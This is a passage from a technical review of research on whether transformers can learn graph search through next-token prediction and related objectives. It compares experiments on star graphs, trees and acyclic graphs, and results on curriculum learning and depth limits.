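Other results fit less well. Frydenlund concludes that decomposition is necessary, but models learned the task without it when each arm's edges appeared in order from the root. In those experiments, all stars had the same size, the targets were always leaves, and teacher forcing was complete. The encoder-decoder models of 2024 also fit less well, since a second target for the same tree is no easier than the first. Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer only on the final answer, and it still solved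 stars with m = 3, though two backward steps may be few enough to learn at once.

These results better support a weaker claim. A decoder-only model trained on stars has at least two difficulties: joining edges that appear in either order, and learning a long chain of steps all at once. On small stars, removing either difficulty can be enough for the model to learn the task. Frydenlund's experiment combining masking with edge ordering supports this. On stars with five arms of eight edges, masking alone never worked, but 60% of runs succeeded when the edges were also ordered. Ordering alone had already failed with arms of six edges.

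D-ary trees are more general than split trees, since a node can have up to four children. With m = 4 and m = 6, only nine of 40 runs with D-ary trees reached 95%, compared with 32 of 40 with split trees. This is also hard to explain, because D-ary trees contain forks close to the target too, which should help.

Frydenlund's explanation is that a D-ary tree often has several correct answers, because the model may visit the dead ends in any order. The training signal then spreads the probability evenly over all the acceptable children. Models that fail on star graphs guess evenly among the root's neighbours, so this training may reinforce the behaviour it should remove. The explanation is plausible, but Frydenlund proposed it after seeing the result and didn't test it separately.

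The success rate also makes the failure look more complete than it was. In 37 of the 40 runs, the models beat chance by more than ten percentage points, which never happened with standard training. The models evidently learned something about finding the first node from the D-ary trees, but not enough to find it reliably.

A more general weakness is that the explanation doesn't define exactly what counts as an easier version. When masking leaves an earlier answer node visible, the model can reach the next hidden one by walking forward from it instead of using the backward walk. In a split tree, the extra forks always have two branches, even if the star in the test has five. Both methods work anyway, so the easier problems don't have to match the full one exactly. But without a rule for how close the match must be, one can credit a success to the easier versions and blame a failure on their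 being the wrong kind. Frydenlund acknowledges that a formal definition is difficult and that the experiments don't explain why decomposition should be necessary.

The experiments show that an ordinary decoder-only transformer can learn the star task from next-token prediction if the training examples include easier cases. Frydenlund concludes that the broader claim against next-token prediction is "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". Bachmann and Nagarajan's narrower finding still holds, since standard training on stars of a single size also failed in these experiments.

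### Why the methods stop working on larger stars

None of the five changes works on stars of every size, but ranking kept working on larger stars than the other four did. With m = 11, all ranking runs succeeded with two or three arms, 60% with four and none with five. With m = 14, 60% succeeded with two arms and none with three.

Some of these failures look like unfinished training. At both lengths, every run with ranking beat chance by more than ten points, even where no run reached 95%. A model that beats chance on a star has usually found the method, so more examples might have been enough. But with three or more arms of eight edges, no run with masked stretches got clearly above chance, so there is no sign that those models had started to learn.

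The methods also differ in how many useful predictions each example contains. Masking, ranking and split trees can supply several within one answer. With nearer targets or mixed lengths, the model can still use the shortcut for every node after the first, so each example contains only one. Frydenlund suggests that this may explain the limited success of nearer targets and mixed lengths.

Depth could be another limit. A model that climbs one edge per layer needs ten layers for the ten backward steps in an arm of 11 edges, and these models had only eight or nine. Ranking still succeeded at that length in every run with two or three arms. Those models probably joined longer stretches in parallel, as in the logarithmic program, but Frydenlund didn't examine their internal computations to check. It is also unclear whether the logarithmic method is harder to learn than the linear one.

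Frydenlund expects that more general graphs, in which each smaller problem closely resembles the full one, would help models scale. Saparov and colleagues trained models on such graphs, and the models had similar trouble as the graphs grew, so the star shape can't be the only cause of the difficulty.

### Back to the two results of 2024

Binary trees include easier versions of the problem without any change to the training. A single route can contain a hard choice, a moderate one and an easy one, as in the nine-node example at the start. At a fork just above the target, the model only has to match a label. One level higher, it needs to find the target's parent, and one level above that, the target's grandparent. The depth of the target also varies from tree to tree, which has much the same effect as mixing arm lengths.

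Teacher forcing helps a model learn to search on a binary tree but hinders it on a star. On a star, a model given the correct earlier nodes can fill in the rest of the answer by lookup. On a binary tree, those nodes bring the model to forks near the target, where two edges leave the current node. A lookup can't decide between them, so the model has to use the target, but it needs only a short search.

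Other features of the two studies are less likely explanations. Both put the question after the edges and used fixed training sets of similar size. Brinkmann and colleagues used separate tokens for parents and children and a biased tree generator, but Maltoni and Ferrara removed each of these and their models still succeeded. The binary trees used only 16 labels, compared with 100 for the stars, but Frydenlund's models failed on stars even when there were only as many labels as nodes. The mix of trees in the training data is therefore the most likely cause.

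This is an inference, because no experiment in these papers switches only the task and holds everything else fixed. Frydenlund uses decomposition to explain why Saparov and colleagues succeeded on general graphs, and applying that explanation to Brinkmann and colleagues' binary trees is a further inference. The closest experimental support comes from the split-tree results, where adding forks near the target made stars learnable. The binary-tree model's score is also partly due to its rule of avoiding leaves, which doesn't help on a star with equal arms.

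A direct test would take little compute. A star with three arms of five edges has 16 nodes, the same as the binary trees, and its target lies within the five edges that the six-layer model can climb. If the explanation is right, Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer should stay at one-in-three accuracy when trained only on such stars in its usual input format, and should learn them once binary trees are added to the training data.

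## Do training objectives that predict further ahead solve the task?

Frydenlund's ranking method makes the model score the later nodes of a route before it writes the first one. Other researchers have applied the same idea in general-purpose training methods that need no knowledge of graphs. Each of these methods solves star graphs on which standard next-token training does no better than chance, although one does so by avoiding the long internal search.

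### Predicting several tokens from one position

In multi-token prediction, a transformer has several output heads, which are final layers that each turn the same internal vector into probabilities for a different future token. With k output heads, the loss for a sequence of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) Σ_t (1/k) Σ_j log p_j(x_(t+j) | x_1 … x_t),

where t runs over the positions, j runs from 1 to k, and p_j is the probability that output head j gives to the correct token j places ahead. With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. At test time the model uses only its first output head and writes one token at a time.

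In the ten-node star with the answer 4 8 2 7, a model that predicts the next k = 3 tokens must predict 8, 2 and 7 at the position of the 4, before seeing any of them. It can copy the 7 from the question, reach 2 with one backward step and reach 8 with another. Teacherless training also requires the model to predict these nodes without seeing them, but it does so by removing the correct nodes from the input. Multi-token prediction keeps them in the input, so the model can still use the Clever Hans shortcut at every later position.

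Jianhao Huang and colleagues tested the method in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. A transformer with 16 million parameters, trained on 500,000 examples to predict one extra token (k = 2), reached 100% accuracy on stars with two arms and m = 4. With next-token prediction, accuracy stayed at 50% at every dataset size they tried.

Predicting one extra token is a small change to the objective. At the root, the additional output head has to find the arm's second node, which is two steps back from the target, while the first node is three steps back. Two steps may be few enough for the model to learn directly, as they were for Xu and colleagues' small transformer, and it could then add the third. If so, k = 2 should stop working on longer arms, but Huang and colleagues report no results for arms of more than four edges.

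Huang and colleagues also trained models on small binary trees that fork at every intermediate node, where the shortcut fails. Next-token models improved with more data and more parameters but still did worse than multi-token models in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited. Huang and colleagues conclude that multi-token prediction does more than remove the shortcut. They caution that a large next-token model could memorise every possible tree of this size, given around 500,000 examples, so the comparison is more meaningful with less data or smaller models.

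The other two tasks are number puzzles and logic puzzles. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 with (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). In 3-SAT, it must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Tokens predicted (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
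| Countdown | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| 3-SAT | 10.4 | 28.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

The 3-SAT formulas have 45 clauses and seven variables. If each variable takes one token, a model that predicts seven tokens ahead has to choose the whole assignment at the start. Predicting further ahead helps much less on Countdown, where predicting one extra token makes almost no difference. The Countdown figures are the best scores reached during training, while the 3-SAT figures come from the end of training.

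### Why an extra output head helps

Huang and colleagues also prove a result about how the method works, for a very small star and a simplified transformer. The star has two arms of two edges, such as 4 8 7 and 4 9 3. With target 7, the model reads ten tokens, with the target placed before the root:

```
8 7 4 9 9 3 4 8 7 4
```

At the last position it must output 8. The transformer has two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward networks. It can solve the puzzle in two moves:

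1. In the first layer, every position copies the label just before it. The last position receives 7, the target. The 7 in the edge 8 7 receives 8, its parent.
2. In the second layer, the last position looks for the edge that ends in 7 and copies the 8 stored there.

Brinkmann and colleagues' circuit for binary trees begins in the same way. Training has to find these two moves, and the two output heads provide different feedback. Let Z be the list of labels, A₁ the first layer's attention weights with one row per position, a₁ the last row of A₁, and a₂ the second layer's attention weights at the last position. The predictions are

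first node: f₁ = a₂ A₁ Z

target: f₂ = a₁ Z

The extra output head has to predict 7, so its loss is −log f₂(7). The formula for f₂ includes nothing from the second layer, so this loss adjusts only the first layer. The target is always just before the last position, but it is at any given place in the edge list only some of the time. The first layer therefore learns to attend one place back. Because attention in the proof depends only on distance, every other position also learns to attend one place back, including the 7 in the edge list. The second layer then only has to match labels. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling.

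Under next-token prediction, the first layer gets feedback only through the second, which starts untrained and spreads its attention evenly over all ten positions. The correct answer, 8, appears somewhere in the edge list but never in the second-to-last position, which holds the target. The initial feedback therefore pushes the first layer away from attending to the previous position, which it must learn to do to solve the task.

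The proof covers only a star with m = 2, which Xu and colleagues exclude because a single lookup of the target's neighbour solves it. It therefore does not cover learning the chain of backward steps that makes longer stars hard. It also assumes that the layers are trained one after the other, with the first held fixed while the second learns. For next-token prediction, it gives only the direction of the first adjustment. Ordinary transformers can overcome a bad start at this length, since one learned m = 3 from the first node alone.

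Huang and colleagues also fix which layer each output head reads, a choice they based on the weights of trained models. In a standard transformer, however, all the output heads read the last layer, so feedback from the extra head also passes through the layers in between.

The proved solution doesn't complete the route. After the model outputs 8, it again uses the 7 one place back, so it outputs 8 a second time instead of 7. The error persists because the feedback that should correct it is close to zero. The paper's claim that the total loss is almost zero holds only if the loss from this error is left out.

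Evidence from a larger model is more encouraging. Huang and colleagues trained a standard transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters on one million stars with five arms and m = 4. With next-token prediction, it scored 97% on the training examples and 20% on new ones. With multi-token prediction (k = 3), it scored 100% on both. When choosing the first node, the next-token model attended mostly to the root, in layers 7 and 8, while the multi-token model attended mostly to the target, in layers 3 and 4. Attention to the target is consistent with a backward search, but any successful method has to use the target. Huang and colleagues did not trace the later steps or test them by intervening in the network.

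### Reading the answer from both ends

Hu and colleagues, who proved the link between stars and parity, designed the Belief State Transformer to avoid that problem. It has two encoders. The forward encoder reads the beginning of a sequence, and the backward encoder reads the end. From one vector supplied by each, the model predicts both the token that follows the beginning and the token that precedes the end. If f stands for the forward vector and b for the backward vector, the loss for each pair is

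−log P_next(next token | f, b) − log P_prev(previous token | f, b).

Training covers every way of cutting out a middle section. Suppose the beginning runs up to the 4 in the answer 4 8 2 7:

| End shown to the model | Token before the end | Token after the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 7 | 8 | 8 |

The middle column is a backward walk with feedback at every step. The backward encoder sees only the end of the answer, so information about the edges has to come from the forward vector. That vector must therefore contain enough to reconstruct the whole route. Hu and colleagues call such a vector a belief state, meaning a summary of the past from which one can generate the future with the right probabilities. In an ideal model,

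P(8 2 7 | beginning) = P_prev(7 | f) × P_prev(2 | f, 7) × P_prev(8 | f, 2 7),

so f is sufficient. At test time the model gets an empty end, runs only the forward encoder and writes from left to right as usual.

Hu and colleagues trained on three sizes of star: two arms with m = 4, five arms with m = 4, and two arms with m = 19. They used eight million examples per size and 50 possible labels. The Belief State Transformer solved all three. Without the previous-token prediction or the backward encoder, it did no better than guessing. Small probes could recover every future node from the forward vector. During training, the vector came to represent the last nodes of the route before the earlier ones. Teacherless GPT-2 large learned the nodes in the same order.

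They also prove that multi-token prediction doesn't guarantee a belief state. Suppose the only sequences are DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, all equally likely. After either D or S, each of the next two tokens is A or B with equal probability, so a model that predicts them separately can ignore the difference between D and S, even though it determines whether the two tokens match. This doesn't matter on a star, where the question determines the entire route, so predicting each node separately is enough to give the whole route.

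The main drawback is slow training, because a sequence of T tokens has on the order of T² pairs of beginnings and ends. On a dataset of short stories, the original version trained about 15 times more slowly than a standard transformer, and an improved version that samples a small share of the pairs was still almost four times slower.

### Predicting the next internal state

A cheaper way to encourage belief states comes from Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, several of whom also worked on the Belief State Transformer. They add a small network that takes the transformer's final vector at one position, together with the next token, and predicts the transformer's final vector at the next position. The loss has three parts:

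L = L_token + λ₁ L_state + λ₂ L_KL

L_token is the next-token loss. L_state measures the distance between the predicted vector and the real one, and L_KL measures the difference between the token probabilities those two vectors produce. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three losses. The small network can feed its own prediction back in to look several steps ahead. After training, Teoh and colleagues discard the small network for ordinary generation, so the transformer runs exactly as before.

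On the ten-node star, the small network receives the vector at 4 and the token 8, and must produce a vector from which the model can read 2. It has no access to the edge list, so the vector at 4 must already contain what comes after 8. If the model hasn't found the correct arm, this vector has to hold the rest of every arm. Finding the correct arm leaves much less to store, which may be why the method favours it, though Teoh and colleagues did not examine the structure of the vectors.

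They returned to the original training conditions, with 200,000 examples and 100 labels. Next-latent prediction solved close to 100% of stars at all three sizes: two arms with m = 9, five arms with m = 4, and seven arms with m = 6. No other method in their comparison did this, even multi-token prediction that extended far enough ahead to cover the target. The Belief State Transformer solved the first two sizes but began to fail with seven arms. Adding next-latent prediction also substantially raised Mamba's accuracy on the five-arm star, so the benefit isn't specific to transformers.

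Teoh and colleagues attribute the advantage to richer feedback, because a whole vector carries more information than a single correct token. Their Countdown results support this when training extends only one token beyond the next. In that setting, next-latent prediction scored 54.8%, compared with 39.2% for multi-token prediction and 33.1% for next-token training. But with eight tokens beyond the next, next-latent prediction scored 58.7% and multi-token prediction scored 57.3%, so predicting more tokens closed most of the gap. These scores can't be compared with Huang and colleagues' Countdown results, which used different puzzles and twice as many examples.

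### Filling in the route in any order

The methods so far change what a model learns from, but the model still writes from the root to the target. A discrete diffusion model can write in another order. During training, it learns to restore randomly masked tokens, and every position can use information from every other. To answer, it starts with every answer position masked and fills them in over several forward passes, usually starting with the tokens it predicts with the most confidence.

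On the ten-node star, the easiest token to fill in is the 7, which the question names. With 7 in place, the model can find 2 by looking up one edge, and then 8 in the same way:

```
_ _ _ 7
_ _ 2 7
_ 8 2 7
4 8 2 7
```

The model can fill in the 4 at any point, because the question names it too. It can use each filled position in the next pass, so it never has to take all the backward steps in a single pass. Reversing the answer gives a next-token model the same advantage, but the researcher chooses that order, whereas a diffusion model finds it during training.

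In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Itamar Trainin and colleagues recorded the order in which trained models filled in 20,000 test routes. At every size examined, the models worked mostly from the target back to the root. On stars with two arms and m = 19, the models got 99.96% of individual nodes right, so at least about 99% of complete routes were correct.

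The models also adapted to other layouts. When Trainin and colleagues put forks at both ends of the route and named a node in the middle, the models started there and worked outward in both directions. When the models had to complete the first half of the answer before starting the second, they filled in the first half forward and the second half mostly backward.

Diffusion models needed far fewer examples than next-token models to reach 95% accuracy, and the gap grew with the size of the star. The advantage disappeared when Trainin and colleagues asked for only the first node, which left no other positions for intermediate work, and when they reversed the answer for both kinds of model. The order in which the models write the answer therefore explains the difference, and they conclude that the diffusion models had found a shortcut instead of learning to look ahead.

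Accuracy falls as the models fill in more tokens per pass, which shows how little they search internally. On the m = 19 stars, they predicted 99.6% of nodes correctly with two tokens per pass, 75.6% with four and 35.6% with eight. With eight, accuracy in the middle of the route was only about 4%.

In the same study, Trainin and colleagues' next-token models failed with the usual loss on the answer alone. Unexpectedly, they exceeded 95% accuracy at most sizes when the loss also covered the edge list and the question, given up to 50 million different examples. Their accuracy rose in two jumps during training, with a long plateau between them. The first jump came at the same time as the diffusion models' only jump, which suggests that both kinds of model had learned to follow single edges at that point.

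It is unclear why predicting random edges helps, and Trainin and colleagues leave the question open. The edges aren't completely random, because a label that has appeared as a child will usually appear again as a parent. Learning such regularities may teach a model to connect edges.

### How the results compare

| Method | Tested by | Size of star | Training examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
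| Next-token | Huang and colleagues | d = 5, m = 4 | 1 million | 20% |
| Multi-token, k = 2 | Huang and colleagues | d = 2, m = 4 | 500,000 | 100% |
| Multi-token, k = 3 | Huang and colleagues | d = 5, m = 4 | 1 million | 100% |
| Belief State Transformer | Hu and colleagues | d = 2, m = 4; d = 5, m = 4; d = 2, m = 19 | 8 million | Solved all three |
| Belief State Transformer | Teoh and colleagues | d = 2, m = 9; d = 5, m = 4 | 200,000 | Solved both |
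| Belief State Transformer | Teoh and colleagues | d = 7, m = 6 | 200,000 | Began to fail |
| Next-latent | Teoh and colleagues | d = 2, m = 9; d = 5, m = 4; d = 7, m = 6 | 200,000 | Close to 100% |
| Diffusion, one token per pass | Trainin and colleagues | d = 2, m = 19 | Up to 50 million | 99.96% of nodes |
| Next-token, loss on all tokens | Trainin and colleagues | Several sizes | Up to 50 million | Above 95% at most sizes |

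The table can't serve as a ranking. Trainin and colleagues trained their models on each example once, while the other studies trained on the same data 40 to 100 times. They also mainly measured how many examples a model needed, rather than its accuracy after a fixed number. Researchers also dispute whether a star is a fair way to compare architectures, since it has no forks when traced backward.

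The Belief State Transformer's failure on seven arms doesn't contradict the original paper, because Hu and colleagues never tested that size. They also used half as many labels and 40 times as much data. The model succeeded in both studies on the only size they both tested, five arms with m = 4.

The results for diffusion disagree more clearly. Trainin and colleagues' models learned five-arm stars, but in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, some runs stopped improving before they had learned the route. The term "multi-token prediction" can also mislead, because Hu and colleagues use it for teacherless training. They report that it fails on five-arm stars, where Huang and colleagues report 100% accuracy for multi-token prediction.

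All four new methods have solved stars with five arms and m = 4 at least once. For larger stars, each method has usually been tested by only one team, so it isn't known which would work best with more or longer arms.

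## Does search hold up as graphs and models grow?

Backward chaining is easy on a tree because every node has only one parent. In a more general graph a node can have several, so a path back from the target can fork just as a path down from the root can. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on such graphs. With the right training data the models learned to search almost perfectly, but as the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and larger models did no better. Later work, including some from Saparov's group, has revised the finding about larger models.

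### Graphs in which a node can have several parents

The graphs are directed and acyclic, which means that each edge runs one way and no route returns to its own start. The model reads a shuffled edge list, a start node and a goal node, and must output the next node on a route to the goal. One of the paper's examples has five edges:

```
    8 --> 4 --> 1
    8 --> 3 --> 6   (goal)
    2 --> 3
```

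From node 8, the answer is 3. A backward walk from 6 leads to 3, and from there to both 8 and 2.

The measure of difficulty is again the lookahead, L. Here the correct path and the longest wrong one both have two edges, so L = 2.

Ordinary random graphs rarely have a lookahead above 2, so Saparov and colleagues built their balanced set. For a given lookahead L, they connect the start to the goal with a chain of L edges and attach other chains of L or L + 1 edges to the start. The resulting graph is close to a star, and a model could still exploit the fact that only the start has no parent and every other node has exactly one. They therefore add a chain that leads into the start, then extra nodes with up to three children and three parents each, which they tend to attach to nodes that already have many edges. Finally, they shuffle the labels.

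The main model had six layers with one attention head each, and every position could use information from every other. It trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes each. Since 41 nodes are just enough for a start node and two chains of 20 edges, the largest possible lookahead is 20. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four such models, which differ only in their training graphs.

| Trained on | Random graphs | Stars | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 12 | L = 14 | L = 16 | L = 20 |
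|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Stars of mixed sizes | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, L up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

In the first row, a model with 99% accuracy on random graphs fails once the lookahead reaches 5, so a single average can be misleading. Its later rise to about 50% is probably due to guessing, because from L = 14 on, 41 nodes can form only two full chains, and a guess between them is right half the time.

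These models learned from feedback on the next node alone, which had failed on star graphs of a single size. The mixture of lookaheads probably made the difference, since it includes the easier versions of the task that Frydenlund considers necessary. The last row shows that the model could handle lookaheads of 13 and 14, just beyond its training range, but its accuracy fell to chance at longer ones.

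### Merging sets of nodes

The six-layer transformer for binary trees climbed one edge per layer. Saparov and colleagues propose that their models search faster by merging sets of nodes. Each node's position stores a set of nodes connected to it. In each layer, the position finds a node on the boundary of its set and adds that node's set to its own. All positions do this at once, so the distance covered can double with every layer.

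For example, a route of 16 edges has nodes numbered from 0 at the start to 16 at the goal. If the sets grow backward, then after the first layer each position holds its node and that node's parent. In the second layer, position 16 looks up node 15, whose set contains node 14. In the third layer, it looks up node 14, whose set by then goes back to node 12.

| Layer | Nodes held at position 16 | Edges covered by merging | Edges covered by one-step climbing |
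|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 to 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 to 16 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 to 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 17 | | | 16 |

Merging covers the route in five layers, while one-step climbing needs 17. But merging requires more memory, because the nodes that will matter aren't known in advance and each position has to store a set of them.

To look for this algorithm in trained models, the researchers altered attention weights one at a time to find those that affected the answer. They then changed parts of the input to see what information each of these weights depended on. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every node of the route to the final position. In the model trained on the full balanced distribution, they could explain 92% to 99% of examples at every lookahead, compared with at most 5% in an untrained network.

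In the model trained on random graphs, the same test also found the algorithm in 88% of examples with a lookahead of 5, although the model's accuracy at that lookahead was 26%. Detecting merges therefore doesn't establish that they are enough to produce the right answer.

The models also did not double their reach at every opportunity. In the balanced model, only about 70% to 85% of merges joined the largest sets available. Saparov and colleagues point out that it did not need to do better, since six layers are more than enough for 20 edges. They use this to explain the poor results beyond L = 14 in the model trained up to 12. The direction of search also varied. One model worked backward from the goal, with jumps of 1, 1, 2 and 4 nodes in its first four layers, as in the worked example, while another seemed to mix both directions.

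### Larger graphs and larger models

To test scaling, Saparov and colleagues kept the model at eight layers and raised the maximum graph size from 9 to 49 nodes. At each size they trained the model from 14 random initializations, with 236 million examples per run. The share of runs that learned the training distribution fell toward zero as the graphs grew. Frydenlund reports the same pattern but describes these graphs as closely related to star graphs, so the two results are less independent than they may appear.

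They then fixed the graphs at 31 nodes and varied the model size from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters. Larger models were faster to reach an early plateau, where training tends to stall, but no faster to go from there to a solution. Decoder-only models with the position encoding common in current language models behaved the same way.

The evidence on data is less clear. The successful model in the table handled 41-node graphs, while models in the scaling runs rarely succeeded at that size. But it was trained on almost four times as many examples as they were, and in larger batches, so some of their failures may be due to too little training. Sixty million parameters is also very small for a language model, and the paper does not establish whether much larger models might learn to search.

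Writing out the search made the task easier to represent, but learning it still became harder as the graphs grew. In one version, the model continued a depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end and then backtracks. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size tested, up to 47 nodes. At 35 nodes, larger models needed fewer examples but more total computation.

In the other version, called selection-inference, the model first picks a visited node that has unvisited children, then names one of them. It did well at picking the node but, on large graphs, did poorly at naming the child. This is odd, because naming a child takes only one lookup and a check against the list of visited nodes.

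A model trained on depth-first search was only 15% accurate when it had to backtrack 15 places. Adding random blank tokens between the visited nodes during training raised its accuracy to 87%, but didn't help with larger graphs.

### What a transformer can express and what training finds

These failures don't mean that a transformer can't do the search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that for every k ≥ 3 some k-layer transformer can check 1 + 2^(k−3) edges ahead before each move of a depth-first search. Seven layers are therefore enough to check 17 edges ahead. The vectors must grow roughly in proportion to the number of nodes because they have to hold sets.

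Their result about training covers much less. They prove that a two-layer model can learn depth-first search, without the extra lookahead, and apply it to any graph with the same number of nodes as the training graph. The proof keeps the first layer fixed and trains only part of the second, on every relabelling of one carefully chosen graph. Nobody has a comparable proof that training produces the doubling layers.

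Ye and colleagues show how much the choice of training data matters even when a solution exists. The range of their simplified transformers triples with each layer. A model trained on graphs beyond its range learns a shortcut, but training only on graphs that are too easy can also make it fail. A one-layer model with a range of three edges failed on longer chains when it was trained only on graphs at most two edges across. It did best when the training graphs went up to its limit.

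### New maps and longer routes

A model could fail on a larger problem because the graph is unfamiliar or because the route is longer. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested these causes separately in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on random walks over several grid maps with blocked streets, so that it learned the layout of each. They then taught it shortest paths on one map of 2,000 nodes and tested it on three others. The model received only two locations and had to answer with a series of compass directions, so it relied on maps stored in its weights. It had already learned the layouts of the "unseen" maps, but had not been trained to find shortest paths on them.

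On those maps, the model found a shortest path more than 90% of the time when the route was no longer than those in training. It did much worse on longer routes, even on the training map. To find out why, Tong and colleagues split each long route into halves of familiar length and tested the model on those too.

| | 21 to 30 steps | 31 to 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
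| Both halves correct when asked separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, given that both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The halves get only slightly harder. If the figure in the last row had stayed at 81.1%, the success rate on the longest routes would have been about 71%. Nearly three quarters of the decline therefore comes from joining parts the model could already solve.

The choice of training examples mattered more than the training method. At one modest budget, accuracy on new maps was 94% when every example had a different question, but 82% when the same budget covered fewer questions with 32 answers each. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for each valid shortest path, prevented the overfitting that occurred when supervised training ran too long, but it never beat the best supervised model on new maps or longer routes. Taking the shortest of ten sampled answers raised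 accuracy at every route length, but accuracy still fell as routes got longer.

Adding a few slightly longer routes to the training data did help. Accuracy on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90% when routes of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1% of the data. Adding routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even at 12% of the data, and adding routes of 80 steps made the model worse.

### Raising the difficulty in stages

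Saparov and colleagues suggested two possible remedies, curriculum learning and looped transformers, and Saparov's group has since tried the first. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, fine-tuned pretrained language models to name the next step of a proof without writing anything else first. They adapted the data generator from *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025), which turns large graphs into sentences about invented attributes. Each stage of the curriculum raises the maximum lookahead by a fixed amount, and the model moves to the next stage when it gets 98% of recent examples right.

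With this curriculum, Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads up to 256. One-step climbing can't explain that, because the model has only 28 layers. Without the curriculum, and with the same computation, accuracy levelled off at about 45%, roughly what guessing between two chains would give. But direct training also succeeded up to a lookahead of 128, though it took 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation, so the curriculum is only part of the reason for the improvement over the 2024 results.

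Pretraining also contributed. With equal budgets, Pythia-1.4B reached a lookahead of 63 starting from its pretrained weights and 23 starting from random ones. The graphs were also simpler in one respect, since the deepest problems had only two chains, like a star with two arms. When Huang, Nickell and colleagues allowed three chains, the lookahead reached within a fixed budget fell from 128 to 72, and when they allowed four, it fell to 64.

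Larger models now did better too. Progress slowed as training continued, and fitted curves level off at lookaheads of 51, 82 and 235 for Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. These ceilings are extrapolations, and they don't depend on size alone, since Qwen3-0.6B passed all three although it is smaller than two of the Pythia models. Scale therefore helped pretrained models on two-chain problems, but not small models trained from scratch on the balanced graphs. No experiment has yet trained a large pretrained model on the balanced graphs with a curriculum.

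Whether a larger model helps can also depend on the shape of the graph. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained four-layer transformers to memorise one graph and predict whether a route led from one node to another. Wider models did better on grids, where comparing the coordinates of two nodes is enough to tell whether a route exists. Extra width brought no comparable gain on a graph made of ten separate chains.

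A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on a harder problem without any new parameters. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a simplified version with three loops to tell which nodes of a graph are connected, using graphs made of four-node paths. On 16-node paths it was perfect with six loops, but failed with too few or too many.

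Their analysis explains the upper limit. After t loops, the model's internal state is

H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E),

where P spreads information one step along the edges, E treats all pairs of nodes alike, and γ is a number that training sets. Each loop triples the distance covered. But if some training graphs are too large to finish in three loops, γ ends up slightly below 1, and the part of the state that depends on the graph shrinks. With γ = 0.999, for example, 99% of it remains after three loops, 69% after six and 4% after eight, by which point the model starts to report connections that don't exist.

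## How many steps can a large language model search without writing anything down?

A small pretrained model learned to choose correctly between chains hundreds of steps long when the problems got harder in stages. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis instead tested how deep a search language models can discover when every training example is equally deep and the only feedback is on the final answer. By their count, the trained models learned to search at most five steps deep, and GPT-5.4, which they could prompt but not train, reached seven.

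### One depth at a time

Xu and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each combination of depth and number of arms, then tested it on new stars of the same size. The model had to output only the first node. This ruled out the Clever Hans shortcut, which works only for predicting later nodes, but it also left the model with no easier predictions to learn from. If Frydenlund is right that easier versions of the task help, this is close to the least helpful way to train on it.

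The paper counts a star of depth m as m planning steps, although walking back from the target to the first node takes only m − 1 steps. The prompt for the language models describes the graph as undirected and does not indicate which end of an edge is nearer the root.

The smallest model is a transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch on 100,000 stars for 500 passes. The other five are pretrained. Four are Qwen models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on their stars for one pass. The fifth is GPT-4o, which Xu and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's service on 100 stars for ten passes. The larger models therefore had far less training on stars than the small transformer. Counting repeats, the small transformer was trained on 50 million examples and GPT-4o on 1,000.

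With three edges per arm, every model had a skill of at least 0.97 (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect), except that the small transformer failed with ten arms. The table shows which of the five numbers of arms (two, three, four, five and ten) each model solved on deeper stars. The number in brackets is the model's lowest skill among those it solved. On the deeper stars that a model did not solve, its skill was at most 0.08. A dash means the paper reports no result.

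| Model | Training stars | Arms solved at m = 4 | Arms solved at m = 5 | Arms solved at m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | None | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | None | – | – |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | All but two (0.99) | None | – |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | All (0.98) | None | – |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | All (0.96) | Four and five only (0.99) | None |
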